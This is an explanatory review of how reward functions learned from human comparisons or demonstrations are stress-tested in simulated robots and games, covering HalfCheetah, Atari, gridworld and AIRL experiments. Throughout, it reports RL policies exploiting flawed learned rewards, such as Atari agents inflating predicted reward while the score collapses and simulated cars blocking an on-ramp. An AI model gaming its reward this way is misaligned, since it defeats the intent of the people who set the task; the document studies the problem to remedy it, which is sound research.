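# Stress tests of learned reward functions in simulated control and robotics

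## How a reward is learned for a simulated robot, and how it can be tested

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error to increase a numerical score, called the reward. Video games come with such a score, but most tasks that people want from a robot do not, and a formula written by hand tends to leave something out. One response is reward learning, in which researchers fit a neural network, the reward model, to human judgements about behaviour or to recordings of skilled behaviour, and then train the robot to maximise the network's output. That output is only an estimate of how good the behaviour is, so training can steer the robot towards behaviour that the network wrongly scores highly. Researchers now often use simulated robots to measure how much harm this does.

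### A simulated runner

HalfCheetah, a simulated flat figure with two legs, appears repeatedly in this literature. Farama Foundation's reference page, *Half Cheetah*, lists nine body parts and eight joints, six of them with motors. At each step, the control program receives the state, 17 numbers that give the positions and speeds of the body parts. It returns an action, six numbers between −1 and 1 that set the torques at the thighs, shins and feet. The simulator then advances by 0.05 seconds and gives a reward equal to the forward speed in metres per second minus a control cost, which is 0.1 times the sum of the squares of the six action numbers. A cheetah moving at 3 metres per second with every motor at half strength earns a reward of 3 − 0.15 = 2.85. An episode always lasts 1,000 steps, or 50 simulated seconds.

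A policy is the rule that turns states into actions, here another neural network. The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, usually with a discount factor γ just below 1 that makes later rewards count for a little less. Yu, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, write the quantity to maximise as

$$J(\pi)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t,a_t)\right],$$

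the expected return of policy π, and an optimal policy is one that no other policy beats on this measure. Training starts from random behaviour, under which the cheetah twitches more or less on the spot. The algorithm runs the policy, works out which actions led to better returns than usual, adjusts the network to make those actions more likely, and repeats, often for a million steps or more. Almost everything it learns about the task comes through the reward.

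### Learning a reward from comparisons

A reward for running can be learned from human judgements if people can recognise good running, even if nobody can write down the formula for speed and torque. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) built the method that most later experiments adapt, in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. A person watches two short clips of the robot, each 1.5 seconds long in the robotics tasks, and picks the better one. For HalfCheetah, the whole instruction was that the robot should move to the right as fast as possible. The person can also declare a tie, which counts as half a vote for each clip, or answer "can't tell", which removes the pair from the data. The team chose comparisons over numerical scores because people gave them more consistently.

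The reward model $\hat r$ assigns a number to every step of a clip. To connect those numbers with the choices people make, Christiano and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for estimating scores from pairwise contests. It sets the probability that a person prefers clip 1 to clip 2 at

$$\hat P(\text{clip 1 preferred})=\frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1}+e^{R_2}},$$

where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the summed rewards of the two clips. If the sums are 3 and 1, then $e^3$ is about 20.1, $e^1$ is about 2.7, and the probability is 20.1 / 22.8, or about 0.88. Only the gap between the sums matters: clips worth 103 and 101 give the same answer. People also slip now and then whatever the clips show, so the team assumed a 10 per cent chance of a random reply, which would pull 0.88 down to about 0.84.

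Fitting the model means choosing the network's weights to minimise the cross-entropy loss, which is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the person's actual choice, summed over all comparisons. In the example (without the allowance for slips), a vote for the first clip adds −log 0.88, or about 0.13, to the loss, and a vote for the second adds about 2.13. Training on a surprising vote therefore pushes the sum of the chosen clip up and the sum of the rejected one down. Because a vote constrains only these totals, how the credit divides among the 30 or so steps of a clip depends on how the network generalises, as does its output for states that appear in no clip.

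The full procedure is a loop. A policy acts in the simulator, and a labeller compares clips of its behaviour. Supervised learning refits the reward model to all the comparisons so far, and reinforcement learning improves the policy on the refitted reward. The improved policy then produces new clips. Christiano and colleagues collected a quarter of their robotics comparisons from a randomly initialised policy and the rest during training, at a decreasing rate. With 700 labels, they nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning on eight simulated robotics tasks.

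*On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions* (McKinney, Krueger and colleagues, 2023) calls the policy inside this loop the sampler. The sampler's good performance is weaker evidence for the quality of the reward model than it seems, because the model can be corrected during training. When the sampler starts to behave in a way that the current reward model overrates, clips of that behaviour can reach the labeller, and the next refit can correct the error. When Christiano and colleagues instead collected all their comparisons at the start, the model captured only part of the true reward, and maximising it sometimes led to bizarre behaviour. A sampler can therefore learn to run under a long series of reward models that are each adequate for one stage of training, even if the last model would be useless for training a new policy from scratch.

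### Learning a reward from demonstrations

The other common source of data is recordings of an expert, and inferring a reward from them is called inverse reinforcement learning. As Yu and colleagues explain, the problem has no unique answer because many different rewards account for the same behaviour. A reward of zero everywhere, for example, makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. The maximum-entropy approach narrows the choice by assuming that the expert produces a trajectory τ, a complete sequence of states and actions, with probability $e^{R(\tau)}/Z$, so each extra unit of reward makes a trajectory about 2.7 times as likely. Training then looks for the reward that makes the recorded trajectories most probable. This is difficult because Z is a sum over every trajectory the body could produce, which in continuous control researchers can only estimate by sampling. Adversarial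 inverse reinforcement learning handles this by training a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from those of a policy that is learning at the same time, and then extracting a reward from the classifier. This method also trains a policy alongside the reward, so the policy's success is weak evidence that the reward would work alone.

### Why test in simulation

On a real task without a known reward formula, a researcher can do little more than watch the trained robot and form an opinion. HalfCheetah has a known formula. The experimenter hides this true reward from the learner, uses it to answer the comparisons, and uses it again at the end to score the resulting behaviour. These computed answers are called synthetic labels. Christiano and colleagues used an oracle that always picked the clip with the higher true reward, while McKinney and colleagues drew each label at random with the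 Bradley-Terry probability, so the clip with the lower reward was often labelled as better when the two rewards were close.

Synthetic labels are cheap and quick to produce. If a reward learned from thousands of flawless ones still produces bad behaviour, careless or inconsistent labellers cannot be the cause. But Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, a benchmark for preference learning, called perfect labels unrealistic and wrote simulated teachers with particular faults: one answers at random in proportion to the Bradley-Terry odds, one flips 10 per cent of its answers, one gives more weight to the end of a clip, and others skip poor pairs or declare ties. The two algorithms they tried did fairly well with correct labels but often did poorly when teachers gave wrong ones. Success with perfect labels is therefore probably an optimistic guide to success with people. Human labels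 can still do better, as Christiano and colleagues found on Ant, a four-legged walker. This was apparently because the instructions put standing upright first, which helped training.

Details of the simulator can also make a test misleading without anyone noticing. Some tasks end the episode when the robot falls, which gives the learner evidence that falling matters even if the reward model has missed it. Christiano and colleagues replaced those endings with a penalty that the agent had to learn. They also removed the torque costs from their tasks, since a person watching a video cannot see torque. McKinney and colleagues kept the control cost but added the cheetah's horizontal position to the state, so that the reward model's inputs included everything the true reward depends on. Without such changes, a reward model might fail because it lacks information, and the experimenter might blame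 the learning method.

### When two different rewards are equally good

Knowing the true reward does not make it possible to subtract it from the learned one and call the difference error. Doubling every reward doubles every return and leaves the order of policies as it was. Adding 5 to every step of HalfCheetah raises the undiscounted return of all policies by the same 5,000, because all episodes have the same length. (In a task that ends when the robot falls, the same constant would pay the robot for staying up, and could change what is optimal.)

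A less obvious change is potential shaping. Pick any function Φ of the state, the height of the torso for instance, and add $\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$ to the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. The cheetah now earns a bonus for lifting its torso and pays it back on the way down. Over a run of T steps the discounted bonuses cancel in pairs and leave only

$$\gamma^{T}\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

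With γ at 0.99 and 1,000 steps, the factor on the first term is about 0.00004, and the second term depends only on the starting state, which no policy controls. Ng and colleagues proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations* that shaping never changes which policies are optimal, and that any other kind of added reward can change them unless more is assumed about the environment. *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) defines two rewards as equivalent if multiplying one by a positive number and then adding a shaping term built from some Φ gives the other. When the discount is below 1, the definition needs no separate term for a constant shift, because a constant Φ produces one.

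How much of this freedom the data remove depends on the labels. If the two clips' reward sums double from 3 and 1 to 6 and 2, the Bradley-Terry probability rises from 0.88 to 0.98. A labeller who errs at the Bradley-Terry rate therefore reveals, over many repetitions, how large the differences in reward are, while an oracle that never errs reveals only which clip is better. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this result in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. They show that, with unlimited data, noisy comparisons of the right kind determine the reward more precisely than perfect ones. They also note that the result depends heavily on that exact form of noise, which real people are unlikely to supply.

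Equivalent rewards share the same best policy, but that policy can be much harder to find with one reward than with another. With 1,400 synthetic labels, the rewards learned by Christiano and colleagues did slightly better than the true reward. They suggest this may be because the learned reward gave credit earlier to behaviour that usually precedes success. A learned reward can also be harder to train on than the true one.

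### Three tests, and three explanations for a failure

One way to test a learned reward is to freeze it, so that no further labels can correct it, then train a new, randomly initialised policy on it and score that policy with the true reward. Another is to search directly for states or trajectories that the learned reward greatly overvalues. A third is to cancel differences in scale and shaping, then compare the learned reward with the true one over a large batch of transitions, without training a policy. EPIC, the distance that Gleave and colleagues proposed, works this way, and *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) keeps EPIC's rule that equivalent rewards are at distance zero.

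McKinney and colleagues call the new policy in the retraining test a relearner. A relearning failure occurs when the relearner earns a low true return although the sampler had behaved well, and they found such failures in HalfCheetah. The test is demanding because the relearner starts in states that the trained sampler had stopped visiting long before, and may then reach others that the sampler never visited. Passing it does not prove that the learned reward is correct. Gleave and colleagues imagine a user who ranks three outcomes A, B, C from best to worst, and a model that has learned the order A, C, B. The agent goes to A and appears perfectly trained, but if a change in the environment makes A unreachable, it goes to C, the outcome the user ranks last.

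A learned reward can fail the test in more than one way. One is exploitation, where the policy finds behaviour that the model overrates, so the learned reward climbs while the true reward falls or stays low. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (2026) reports a recent case. A reward model was frozen after random exploration, and an Ant policy was trained on it in a version of the task where the reward the agent observes includes an exploitable bonus. The frozen model's predicted return followed the inflated observed reward rather than the true performance.

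A reward model can also fail through lack of guidance, when it gives an untrained policy too little signal to improve on. The relearner then does badly by both measures, and no exploit turns up. McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that this happens in HalfCheetah because a skilled sampler fills the data with clips of good running. They suggest that too few comparisons cover the transition from flailing to running, so the reward model is fitted to states that an untrained policy never reaches.

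A retrained policy can also perform badly when the learned reward is good, because reinforcement learning is unreliable. Gleave and colleagues therefore object that retraining alone cannot tell a bad reward from an algorithm that failed to optimise a good one. Tien, He and colleagues (2022) check for this in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* by training a second policy on the true reward and scoring both policies with the learned one. On Reacher, a task in which a jointed arm must touch a target, the policy trained on the learned reward scored 45.0 under that reward, and the competent policy trained on the true reward scored 3.4. Their true returns were −42.7 and −5.6 respectively. The fault therefore lay in the learned reward, because the algorithm had found behaviour that this reward scored far above real success.

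If the competent policy instead scores higher on the learned reward too, exploitation is no longer the explanation, but the check doesn't show whether the reward gave too little guidance or the algorithm failed. Running the same algorithm with the same settings on the true reward helps to separate these two explanations, as does knowing how the sampler was trained. McKinney and colleagues trained their HalfCheetah relearners with the algorithm and settings that had already trained the samplers to run, so the algorithm is unlikely to be the problem. The two explanations still overlap somewhat, because a reward that gives too little guidance for one algorithm may give enough for another that explores more widely.

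## Training new policies on rewards learned from preferences

A reward model that has successfully trained one policy can fail to train a new one. Experiments that test for this failure differ mainly in which clips the labeller saw before the reward stopped changing.

### Labels from the start of training only

In a 2017 ablation experiment, Christiano and colleagues tested the contribution of labelling throughout a policy's training by collecting all the labels at the beginning instead. The reward model still received its usual number of synthetic labels, 700 for each simulated robotics task and about 5,500 for each Atari game. The resulting policies generally did poorly, based on averages of five runs for the robotics tasks and three for the games.

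The clearest example came from Pong, in which two players bat a ball back and forth and a player scores when the opponent misses. Some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so their rallies repeated the same sequence of shots indefinitely. Christiano and colleagues attribute such behaviour to the change in the states a policy visits as it improves. A Pong policy early in training constantly misses the ball and rarely scores, so its clips probably contain many examples of what to avoid and few of what to aim for.

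These reward models were trained on little skilled behaviour. Their failure is therefore weak evidence that a model from the end of a successful run would also fail, because that model's training data include plenty of skilled behaviour.

### A frozen reward in Atari

In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*, Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested a learned reward model. Their work is a precursor to the control experiments rather than one of them, because an Atari agent picks one of 18 joystick actions, while a simulated robot sets continuous torques.

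The agent first imitated recordings of an expert player, then trained for 50 million steps on a reward model that the team refitted every 100,000 steps. A synthetic labeller supplied 6,800 comparisons of 25-step clips, 500 of them at the start and the rest at a decreasing rate. The labels covered at most 340,000 steps, less than 1 per cent of the agent's experience. The reward network's input was the last four frames of the game, with the score blacked out so that the network could not read the reward off the screen. For each of nine games, the team took the reward model from their best run, froze it, and trained a new agent on it from scratch for 50 million steps.

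New agents trained on a finished reward model did not do significantly better in any game than agents trained with continuing labels, although a fixed reward should be easier to learn from than one that keeps changing. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, they did much worse. Their predicted return climbed steeply in these three games while the game score collapsed, which shows that they were exploiting the reward model. Lack of guidance cannot explain the low scores, because the agents easily found ways to increase the learned reward. The published learning curves show only one run per game, however, so they are weak evidence of how often a frozen reward from the same game would fail.

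All three games require a lot of exploration. In Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the score also changes so rarely that many pairs of clips tie because neither contains any points. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the loopholes partly to timing. The network can predict a clip's total reward about right but assign it to the wrong frames. For instance, a network that gives reward slightly before the character picks up a key would give an agent a reason to hover beside the key and never take it.

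Most of the reward models had seemed sound in another check, in which the team plotted the learned reward against the true reward over stretches of 25 and 1,000 steps played by the trained agent. With synthetic labels, the two agreed reasonably well in most games, including Montezuma's Revenge. A reward model that agrees with the true reward on the states a skilled agent visits can therefore still fail when a different agent searches for high reward.

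### A larger training budget in HalfCheetah

The Atari test fills about half a page of a longer paper, and the team did not study what makes a frozen reward more or less likely to fail. McKinney and colleagues studied this in HalfCheetah by varying how much reinforcement learning the sampler does between rounds of labelling.

Each run had 50 rounds of about 40 comparisons, or 2,000 in total, between clips of 50 steps (2.5 simulated seconds). The reward model was a single network that took the state, the action and the next state as input. The sampler's training budget ranged from 1 million to 8 million steps per run, while the number of comparisons stayed the same. At each budget, McKinney and colleagues learned ten reward models and trained five relearners on each, for 50 relearners per budget. Both the samplers and the relearners used soft actor-critic, a reinforcement learning algorithm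 that also rewards the policy for keeping its actions somewhat random.

As expected, samplers with larger training budgets earned higher true returns. But the longer a sampler had trained, the lower the true return of the relearners, the new policies trained on its reward model. Ranking the reward models by their samplers' true returns would therefore have put the worst ones first.

McKinney and colleagues suspect that the mix of clips is responsible. They plotted the true reward of the clips from one run at the smallest training budget, 1 million steps, and one at the largest, 8 million. The clips from the longer run were concentrated at high rewards, while those from the shorter run covered the whole range. The experiment's design makes this difference plausible. The sampler trains for 20,000 steps between rounds at the smallest budget and 160,000 at the largest. If the rounds are evenly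 spaced, all 2,000 comparisons at the smallest budget fall within the first million steps of training. At the largest budget only about 250 do, and the other 1,750 use clips from a sampler that has already trained for at least a million steps.

McKinney and colleagues hypothesize that the reward network overfits to good running, which could happen even if every label were correct. The network could predict the comparisons well and still be of little use for training a policy that is just starting to learn.

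The experiment is consistent with this explanation but doesn't rule out others. Raising the budget changes the spread of the clips, but also how far the sampler has optimised each intermediate reward model and which behaviours it has discovered. A direct test would keep the sampler's budget at 8 million steps and replace some late comparisons with comparisons of early clips. If the relearners then recovered, the mix of clips would be the cause. McKinney and colleagues did not run this test, and their evidence about the clips comes from one example run at each budget.

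### Exploited reward or missing guidance

The HalfCheetah experiment also does not show how the relearners failed. McKinney and colleagues scored them only with the true reward and did not compare relearner and sampler under the learned one. A low true return could mean that the relearners exploited the learned reward or that it gave them too little guidance.

A researcher could check for exploitation by scoring both the relearner and the sampler with the frozen reward network, much as Tien and colleagues did with their two policies on Reacher. The HalfCheetah study lacks that measurement, so it shows that the final reward models were poor at training new policies, but not that they gave higher rewards to worse behaviour.

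One detail of the method makes lack of guidance somewhat more likely. Soft actor-critic learns from a stored record of past steps, and McKinney and colleagues recomputed the rewards in the sampler's record each time they refit the reward model. Late in training, the sampler had many examples of good running, each labelled with the newest reward. A relearner starts without such a record and has to discover how to run by itself. A reward model that was adequate for the sampler could therefore be useless to the relearner, even if it ranked every complete run correctly.

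The two problems need different fixes. Correcting an exploited reward requires labels on the particular behaviour it overrates, which may not appear in more clips of ordinary beginners. If the reward instead gives too little guidance, the fix is to add those clips or to start with a new policy that already has some skill.

### Spurious rewards in unvisited cells

The cause is much easier to see in the same paper's second experiment. The environment, "stay inside", is a closed grid of 20 by 20 cells. A wall with a gap two cells wide divides it into an outside half and an inside half. True rewards range from −1 to +10, and the agent earns reward by staying inside. The labeller made 2,500 comparisons of 30-step clips over 100 rounds, and a tenth of the comparisons were between clips of random behaviour. The sampler trained for 500,000 steps.

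The grid is small enough to calculate a nearly optimal policy for any reward, so McKinney and colleagues computed the relearner's policy directly instead of training it by trial and error. The computed policy still occasionally takes a worse action, but it cannot fail because of unlucky exploration or a reward signal too weak to guide an untrained policy. If it earns a low true return, the learned reward must favour the wrong behaviour.

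With a single reward network, some relearners did substantially better than their samplers, and almost as many did substantially worse, with returns near zero. The samplers had spent most of their time inside, so the data often contained too few clips from the outside half to constrain the network's output there. In some runs the network happened to assign an outside cell a higher reward than any cell the sampler had visited regularly, and the computed policy headed for that cell. McKinney and colleagues call these spurious high values "reward delusions".

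They then trained five networks, each on its own random resampling of the comparisons, and used the average of their normalised outputs as the reward. Every relearner now did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers performed about the same with one network as with five, so testing only the samplers would have shown no benefit.

A simplified calculation shows why averaging can have such a large effect. Suppose a network's output in each of 200 unvisited cells is random, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and the best visited cell has a learned reward of 2. The highest of the 200 random values is about 2.7 on average, so a policy that maximises the learned reward will usually go to an unvisited cell. If the five networks' errors are independent, the standard deviation of their average is $1/\sqrt{5}$, or about 0.45, and the highest value falls to about 1.2. The average is still wrong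 in nearly every unvisited cell, but no longer by enough to exceed the learned reward of the best visited cell.

The calculation holds only if the errors are independent. Averaging cannot remove a mistake that all the networks share, such as one that the comparisons encourage. Christiano and colleagues averaged three reward networks by default, but in their ablation the policies trained only on early labels still did badly, presumably because all three networks lacked the same information. Ibarz and colleagues used a single network in Atari, so nobody knows whether averaging would have closed the loopholes in Montezuma's Revenge. McKinney and colleagues report the benefit of averaging only in the gridworld and warn that what helps in small experiments may not help in larger ones.

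McKinney and colleagues found no budget effect in a smaller, 10 by 10 grid, where the agent starts in the lower left corner and earns 10 for reaching the lower right. More training improved both sampler and relearner at first, then made little difference, and the relearners kept performing slightly better than their samplers. However, the reward models moved further from the true reward, by EPIC distance, after 400,000 steps. The researchers suggest that a small grid leaves little room for partial failure, because the sampler either finds the best policy for the current reward in every round, so the relearner can only match it, or explores so little that reward learning fails.

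Another explanation fits at least as well. The relearner in the grid is computed rather than trained by trial and error, so it skips the clumsy early stage in which a HalfCheetah relearner needs guidance. If too few clips of early behaviour caused the failures in HalfCheetah, a computed policy would avoid them, which would explain why the budget effect vanished in the grid. This is only mild evidence for the hypothesis, because the two environments differ in many other ways. Training the grid relearners by trial and error would be an easy test.

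### Continued labelling as a remedy

Christiano and colleagues, and later Ibarz and colleagues, concluded that labelling should continue while the policy trains. Ibarz and colleagues compared how new labels correct exploits to adversarial training, in which a network learns from inputs chosen to fool it. They found that policies kept exploiting the learned reward only when it was frozen. When labelling continued, the score sometimes dropped temporarily while the learned reward rose, especially when the labels were noisy.

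In Atari, the synthetic labeller provided labels after every round of 100,000 steps, while human labellers worked through a batch about every six hours. The agent completed about 12 rounds in that time, so an exploit could continue for more than a million steps before anyone corrected it.

Continued labelling also cannot help when the labels themselves favour the wrong behaviour. In Pong and Breakout, the human labeller prioritised hitting the ball over scoring points. The reward model learned this priority, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit at the restart. The labeller had tried to help by encouraging intermediate steps. In games that require exploration, similar attempts trapped agents in repetitive, fruitless behaviour.

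The frozen rewards could not reliably train a new policy, even though they came from runs with 500 rounds of labelling in Atari and 50 in HalfCheetah. A new policy would probably need labels on its own behaviour as it trained. Researchers could also collect labels in advance on behaviour that no sampler has produced, as ReQueST does by asking people to judge hypothetical trajectories.

### Whether a good sampler is enough

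These results are not necessarily a problem. If continued labelling produces a cheetah that runs well, the user can keep the policy and delete the reward model, and it doesn't matter that a second policy trained on that model would have failed. The Atari results partly support this view, since no agent did significantly better on a finished reward than on one that was still changing.

McKinney and colleagues concede the point for anyone who needs only a passable policy in the exact environment where it was trained. But they argue that such a method learns a policy from preferences and does not really learn a reward function. In their view, the reward network only gives that process a useful bias.

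This reply is partly about what to call the method, but its practical part concerns reuse. One reason to learn a reward is to use it again, for example with a stronger learning algorithm, a different policy network or a new environment, and all of these can mean training a new policy. The sampler's score is the wrong evidence for whether a reward can be reused in these ways, and in HalfCheetah it pointed in the wrong direction. The objection seems right for a machine whose task and surroundings will never change.

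### A repaired reward that mostly survives retraining

Not every retraining test ends in failure. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, start from a flawed reward that a person has written by hand, called the proxy, and use comparisons only to correct it. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, defines the reward for a step from state $s$ to state $s'$ under action $a$ as

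$$\hat r(s,a,s') = r_{\text{proxy}}(s,a,s') + g(s,a,s'),$$

where the correction $g$ is a neural network.

The retraining test used three simulations with known true rewards. In the first, the policy controls self-driving cars near a motorway on-ramp. The proxy rewards high average speed, and a policy that maximises it makes the cars block the ramp so nobody else can merge. In the second, the policy gives insulin to a simulated patient with type 1 diabetes, and the proxy puts the cost of treatment ahead of the patient's health. In the third, the policy sets lockdown rules during a pandemic. The proxy leaves out the political damage lockdowns cause, so the optimised policy keeps strict rules even when infections are low.

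Each round of repair has three steps:

1. Reinforcement learning trains a policy on the current version of the reward.
2. A synthetic labeller compares that policy's trajectories with those of a reference policy, such as one that imitates a few human drivers.
3. The correction network is trained again, from new initial weights, on all the comparisons so far.

Each round uses 361 comparisons in the traffic simulation, 1,521 in the glucose one and 6,241 in the pandemic one. The loss function adds two penalties to the usual cross-entropy term. One penalty keeps the correction close to zero on pairs of trajectories that the proxy already ranks correctly. The other keeps it close to zero on the better trajectory in pairs that the proxy ranks wrongly, so the easiest way to fix the ranking is to lower the reward of the worse trajectory. This suits proxies that fail by giving too much reward to bad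 behaviour, which is how exploits usually arise.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite the HalfCheetah failures as the reason for their retraining test. They trained new policies on the repaired rewards, using different random seeds and training for longer than they had during repair. In all three simulations, the new policies came close to the best achievable true return. With longer training, performance held or improved in the traffic and pandemic simulations, but in the glucose simulation it eventually declined, after substantially more steps than the repair process had used. They advise training a new policy for the same number of steps as the policies in the repair loop.

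This advice limits what the result can support, because a reward that works only up to a certain amount of optimisation still contains errors that further training can exploit. A user without the true reward would not know when performance had begun to decline. If the reward is reused with a stronger algorithm, the policy may exploit the same errors in fewer steps.

The repair loop may explain much of the success. In HalfCheetah, one sampler kept improving from round to round, so the reward models from late rounds only had to guide a policy that could already run. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues instead trained a separate policy in every round, starting each time from the reference policy's weights, so each round was already a kind of retraining test. When a policy found an exploit, the next batch of comparisons included it. The glucose result is consistent with this explanation, because the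 reward held up for about as much optimisation as the loop had checked and failed some way beyond that.

However, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues do not say whether the retrained policies, which they describe as newly initialised, also began from the reference policy's weights. If they did, the test was easier than the one in HalfCheetah, where relearners began with random behaviour. In a separate experiment, the results of repair were largely unchanged when the reference policy was randomly initialised, which makes it less likely that good starting weights were essential.

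The test is also small, with three seeds per simulation. It covers only the repaired rewards, so it can't show that rewards learned from scratch would have failed under the same conditions. The paper's results in a fourth environment, a small grid in which a robot waters tomatoes, give some indication that they might have. Every policy in the loop there started from random weights. The true reward counts only the first visit to each tomato. After 1,800 comparisons, a reward function learned from scratch gave the robot reward whenever it stood on a tomato cell, because trajectories that reached more of these cells had always been preferred. The new policy went to a single tomato and stayed there. The method used an ensemble of five reward networks, but an ensemble offers little protection against an error that all its members learn from the data.

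### Frozen rewards without a known true reward

Some methods train new policies on the learned reward, but not as a test of that reward. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Nayak, Shaik and colleagues (2026) collected 350 human comparisons of clips in which existing policies and planners drove a simulated off-road vehicle to a goal. People also ticked reasons for each choice, such as safe clearance from obstacles or a shorter path, and the reward network learned to predict both the choices and the reasons. The team then froze the network and trained new policies on its reward, so no further labels could correct it.

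The new policies reached the goal without a collision in 77.5 per cent of trials, against 67.5 per cent for policies trained without the human reward. The training reward for the new policies added the learned human reward, with a weight of 0.2, to a hand-written task reward. The task reward already encouraged progress and reaching the goal, and it penalised collisions. It probably makes the policy less vulnerable to errors in the learned reward, as the proxy may do in Preference-Based Reward Repair. It also hides those errors, because a learned reward that was useless to an untrained policy could still improve the driving of a policy that the task reward had taught to reach the goal.

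Nayak and colleagues had no hidden true reward to score the result against. They could measure success rates, path lengths and clearance from obstacles, but not whether the policies had learned to drive in ways that the reward network scored highly and the person would have rejected. They could have partly tested this by showing the same person clips from the new policies and checking whether the frozen network still predicted the person's choices.

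## Training new policies on rewards learned from demonstrations

The robotics text *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) describes how most algorithms that learn a reward from an expert's demonstrations alternate between two steps. They adjust the reward to better explain the expert's behaviour, then adjust a policy to earn more of that reward. The policy in this loop is a sampler, so here too the reward needs a separate test with a new policy. Researchers have often changed more than the random seed in that test, because they hope to use a reward learned on one robot to train another with a different body or surroundings.

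### Freezing a classifier

The simplest adversarial method is generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), which Ho and Ermon introduced in 2016. Each round has three steps:

1. The current policy, which is random at first, acts in the simulator.
2. A classifier called the discriminator learns to tell the expert's steps from the policy's. Its output D is the estimated probability that a step came from the expert.
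3. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on a reward that rises with D, such as −log(1 − D), so the policy earns more when the discriminator mistakes its steps for the expert's.

The best possible discriminator depends only on how often the expert and the policy take action $a$ in state $s$. If $\rho_E$ and $\rho_\pi$ are those two frequencies, it outputs

$$D(s,a)=\frac{\rho_E(s,a)}{\rho_E(s,a)+\rho_\pi(s,a)}.$$

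If the expert takes a step nine times as often as the policy, D is 0.9 and the reward is about 2.3. Once the policy imitates the expert perfectly, D falls to 0.5 and the reward to about 0.69 at every step, so the discriminator no longer scores any of the policy's actions above the others. For this reason, Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call the GAIL discriminator unsuitable as a reward.

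The formula also gives no value for behaviour that neither the expert nor the policy shows. Once the policy imitates the expert well, it no longer flails, so the final discriminator's output for flailing depends on what the network happens to retain from earlier rounds. A new policy trained from scratch on this reward starts by flailing, so its early training relies on those outputs.

A frozen GAIL discriminator can train new policies from scratch, at least in a simulation of Arctic shipping routes. In *Does Latent Context Help?* (2026), policies trained this way reached held-out goals in 61.7 per cent of episodes, against 8.9 per cent for random actions, though the success rate varied widely, with a spread of 10.6 percentage points. Ni, Sikchi and colleagues (2020) therefore go too far in *f-IRL* when they state that a reward from this kind of training cannot train a new policy from scratch.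 In practice, discriminators rarely reach equilibrium, and they probably keep some of what they learned about earlier, less successful policies, but nothing in the method ensures this.

### A reward term and a shaping term

Fu and colleagues designed adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) so that a usable reward remains at equilibrium. They give the discriminator the form

$$D(s,a,s')=\frac{e^{f(s,a,s')}}{e^{f(s,a,s')}+\pi(a\mid s)},$$

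where π(a|s) is the probability that the current policy picks action $a$ in state $s$. The algorithm knows this probability and inserts it, so the only part to learn is the function $f$. The policy's reward is log D − log(1 − D), which simplifies to $f-\log\pi(a\mid s)$, the learned function plus a bonus for unlikely actions.

At equilibrium the discriminator D still outputs 0.5 everywhere, which now means that $e^f$ equals the expert's action probability. If the expert picks one action with probability 0.8 and another with 0.2, $f$ is about −0.22 for the first and −1.61 for the second, so it still separates good actions from bad ones even though D no longer does.

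This $f$ would be enough to train a new policy in the same environment, but it describes the expert's habits there and not the goal. Suppose the expert turns left at a junction in a maze, and the reward for "left" includes a shaping bonus of 5 for getting closer to the goal. If a new wall blocks the left turn, an agent that pushes against it stays in place, but a reward that depends only on state and action still gives it the 5 at every step. Shaping is harmless when the agent loses the bonus by moving back, but this agent gets the bonus without moving and so never loses it.

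AIRL therefore splits $f$ into two networks:

$$f(s,a,s')=g(s)+\gamma h(s')-h(s).$$

The reward term $g$ receives only the current state, so it cannot reward an action for where it led in the original environment. The shaping term $h$ captures which states are close to success. After training, the experimenter keeps $g$ and trains a new policy on it. Fu and colleagues prove that if the environment is deterministic, the true reward depends only on the state, and training is perfect, then $g$ equals the true reward plus a constant, and $h$ equals the best return achievable from each state plus a constant.

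### When the argument holds

Their theorem says that a state-only reward which produces the optimal policy in one environment will do so under any other dynamics. It requires the true reward to be state-only as well, and the training environment to give the expert enough choices. If $g$ and the true reward $r$ both explain the expert's behaviour, they can differ only by

$$g(s)-r(s)=\gamma\,\mathbb{E}\left[c(s')\right]-c(s)$$

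for some function $c$ of the state. The left side does not depend on the action, so the expected value of $c(s')$ must be the same for every action. In a deterministic environment, this forces $c$ to be equal in any two states that the agent can reach in one step from the same place. Fu and colleagues call such states linked. If chains of links connect all states, which they call the decomposability condition, then $c$ is the same everywhere and $g$ differs from $r$ only by a constant.

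HalfCheetah does not strictly meet these requirements, because its control cost depends on the action. Restricting the reward to states can also make imitation worse. In HalfCheetah, the policy trained alongside a state-only reward scored 891.9, compared with 1,839.8 when the reward network also received the action and 1,811.2 for the expert.

Random transitions cause another problem, which *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024) shows with a three-state counterexample. The middle state leads to each of the three with equal probability, and the agent can never leave the other two. All three states are linked, yet $c$ can differ between them, so the demonstrations do not determine the reward.

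In *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024) propose a replacement condition, $\mathrm{rank}(P-I)=|S|-1$, where $P$ is the matrix of transition probabilities under the expert's policy, $I$ is the identity matrix and $|S|$ is the number of states. They show that a large random transition matrix meets this condition with high probability, and conclude that poor transfer comes from the reinforcement learning algorithm and not from AIRL itself.

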